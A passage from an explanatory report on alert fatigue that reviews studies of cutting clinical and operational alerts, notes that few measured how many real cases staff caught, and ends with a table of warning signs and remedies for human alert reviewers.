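Six reviewers are too few to split into two groups of three, since one unusually careful person could decide the result. The invented company could instead have each reviewer use both designs for several weeks, in random order, and compare how many planted cases they catch with each. It would need about 140 planted cases per design to reliably tell an 85% catch rate from a 95% one. At five a day, that would take about eight weeks for both designs combined, and somewhat longer once the analysis allows for differences between reviewers.

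### What happened when organisations cut their alerts

Some studies mainly measured the alerts or how staff reacted to them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre whose new system gave clinicians an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found that 92% of them were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and introduced a more selective version with 75% fewer alerts. Clinicians accepted more of them, but the paper doesn't establish whether any of the removed alerts were ones patients needed.

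*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports on training for intensive-care nurses. Observers recorded 694 alarms before the training and 522 after it, and the share that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9%. These figures also imply that true alarms rose from about 141 to about 262, and training nurses shouldn't nearly double the number of real problems. The patients may have been sicker in the second period, or the observers may have classified alarms differently, so it is hard to credit the training with the whole change.

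Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, looked at alarm rates and nurses' experience in a 56-bed intensive care unit with software that helps nurses adjust alarm limits for individual patients. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, concluded that new default settings and staff training together were not enough to improve alarm fatigue in another intensive care unit.

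In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) aimed to halve the low-oxygen and high-oxygen alarms that stopped without treatment, from 14 to seven per patient per hour. As a safety check, they tracked how much time the babies spent within the target oxygen range. Any team that cuts alerts could do the same by choosing, before it starts, one measure of harm that must not get worse.

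*Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* counted problems linked to how anaesthesia staff handled alarms, before and after a set of changes. Those linked to poor awareness of monitor alarms fell from 23 to 11. The sample was small, and staff who knew about the changes may have been temporarily more careful.

The strongest study of more selective alerts is the Dutch trial by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. Nine intensive care units began using drug-interaction alerts limited to high-risk combinations, at staggered, randomised times. Staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations after adjustment, according to the summary *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*, and Bell and colleagues also report a shorter stay in intensive care. Five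 of the units had already used interaction alerts and the other four had not, so the average mixes the effect of cutting alerts with the effect of introducing them.

Outside hospitals, the internet company that removed 95% of its alerts measured how quickly engineers recovered from failures. Security teams have reported large rises in the share of alerts that are true, but that share measures what was in the queue, not what analysts caught.

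Of these eight efforts, counting the internet company's, four measured only alarms or staff reactions. The other four also tracked outcomes for patients or systems. None appears to have measured the share of real cases that staff caught, or compared individual staff decisions with a known right answer.

The wider literature on prescribing alerts has the same gap. Of the 69 studies Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 reported better prescribing, but only 11 reported patient outcomes. Seven of the 11 found a benefit, such as fewer falls, and two found no significant effect. Another found more infections after surgery, although its researchers considered the rate acceptable.

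The remaining study shows that counting only risky prescriptions can miss problems an alert causes. It tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The alert improved prescribing, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and some doctors stopped the warfarin by accident. The trial ended early, though Bell and colleagues record no lasting harm.

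### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts fall sharply, but complaints from victims do not | The threshold, a filter or a mute is hiding real cases | Sample the suppressed cases and loosen whichever rule hid the real ones |
| Reviewers close one type of case much faster than they used to | The cases have become easier, or reviewers have stopped reading | Plant cases of that type and have a second person judge a sample |
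| Reviewers dismiss nearly every alert from one rule | The rule is irrelevant, or it fires for the wrong people or at the wrong time | Correct the trigger or retire the rule |
| Reviewers often give no reason for an override | The list of reasons is too long or doesn't fit their cases | Offer a few reasons taken from real overrides |
| Clinicians accept an alert, then enter the same order again | They accepted it only to clear the screen | Count the repeat as an override and ask why they needed the order |
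| Nearly everyone catches more than 90% of planted cases | The planted cases are too easy or too familiar | Replace the easiest ones with copies of recent incidents |
| Reviewers catch planted cases but miss real ones | The planted cases look artificial, or real ones take a new form | Replay incidents that the reviewers have not seen |
| Sampling finds no real cases for months | The threshold is sound, the sample is too small, or the people reading it are skimming | Work out the highest rate the sample allows and plant a known case in it |
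| Two reviewers often disagree | The policy is unclear | Discuss the disputed cases and write down the rule |
| The average wait is steady, but the oldest unread alert keeps getting older | Reviewers take new or high-tier cases first and never reach the rest | Reserve some reviews for old cases, and add staff if the backlog lasts |
| The override rate falls after reviewers start to see confidence scores | Reviewers may be following the score | Hide the score on a random sample and compare the decisions |
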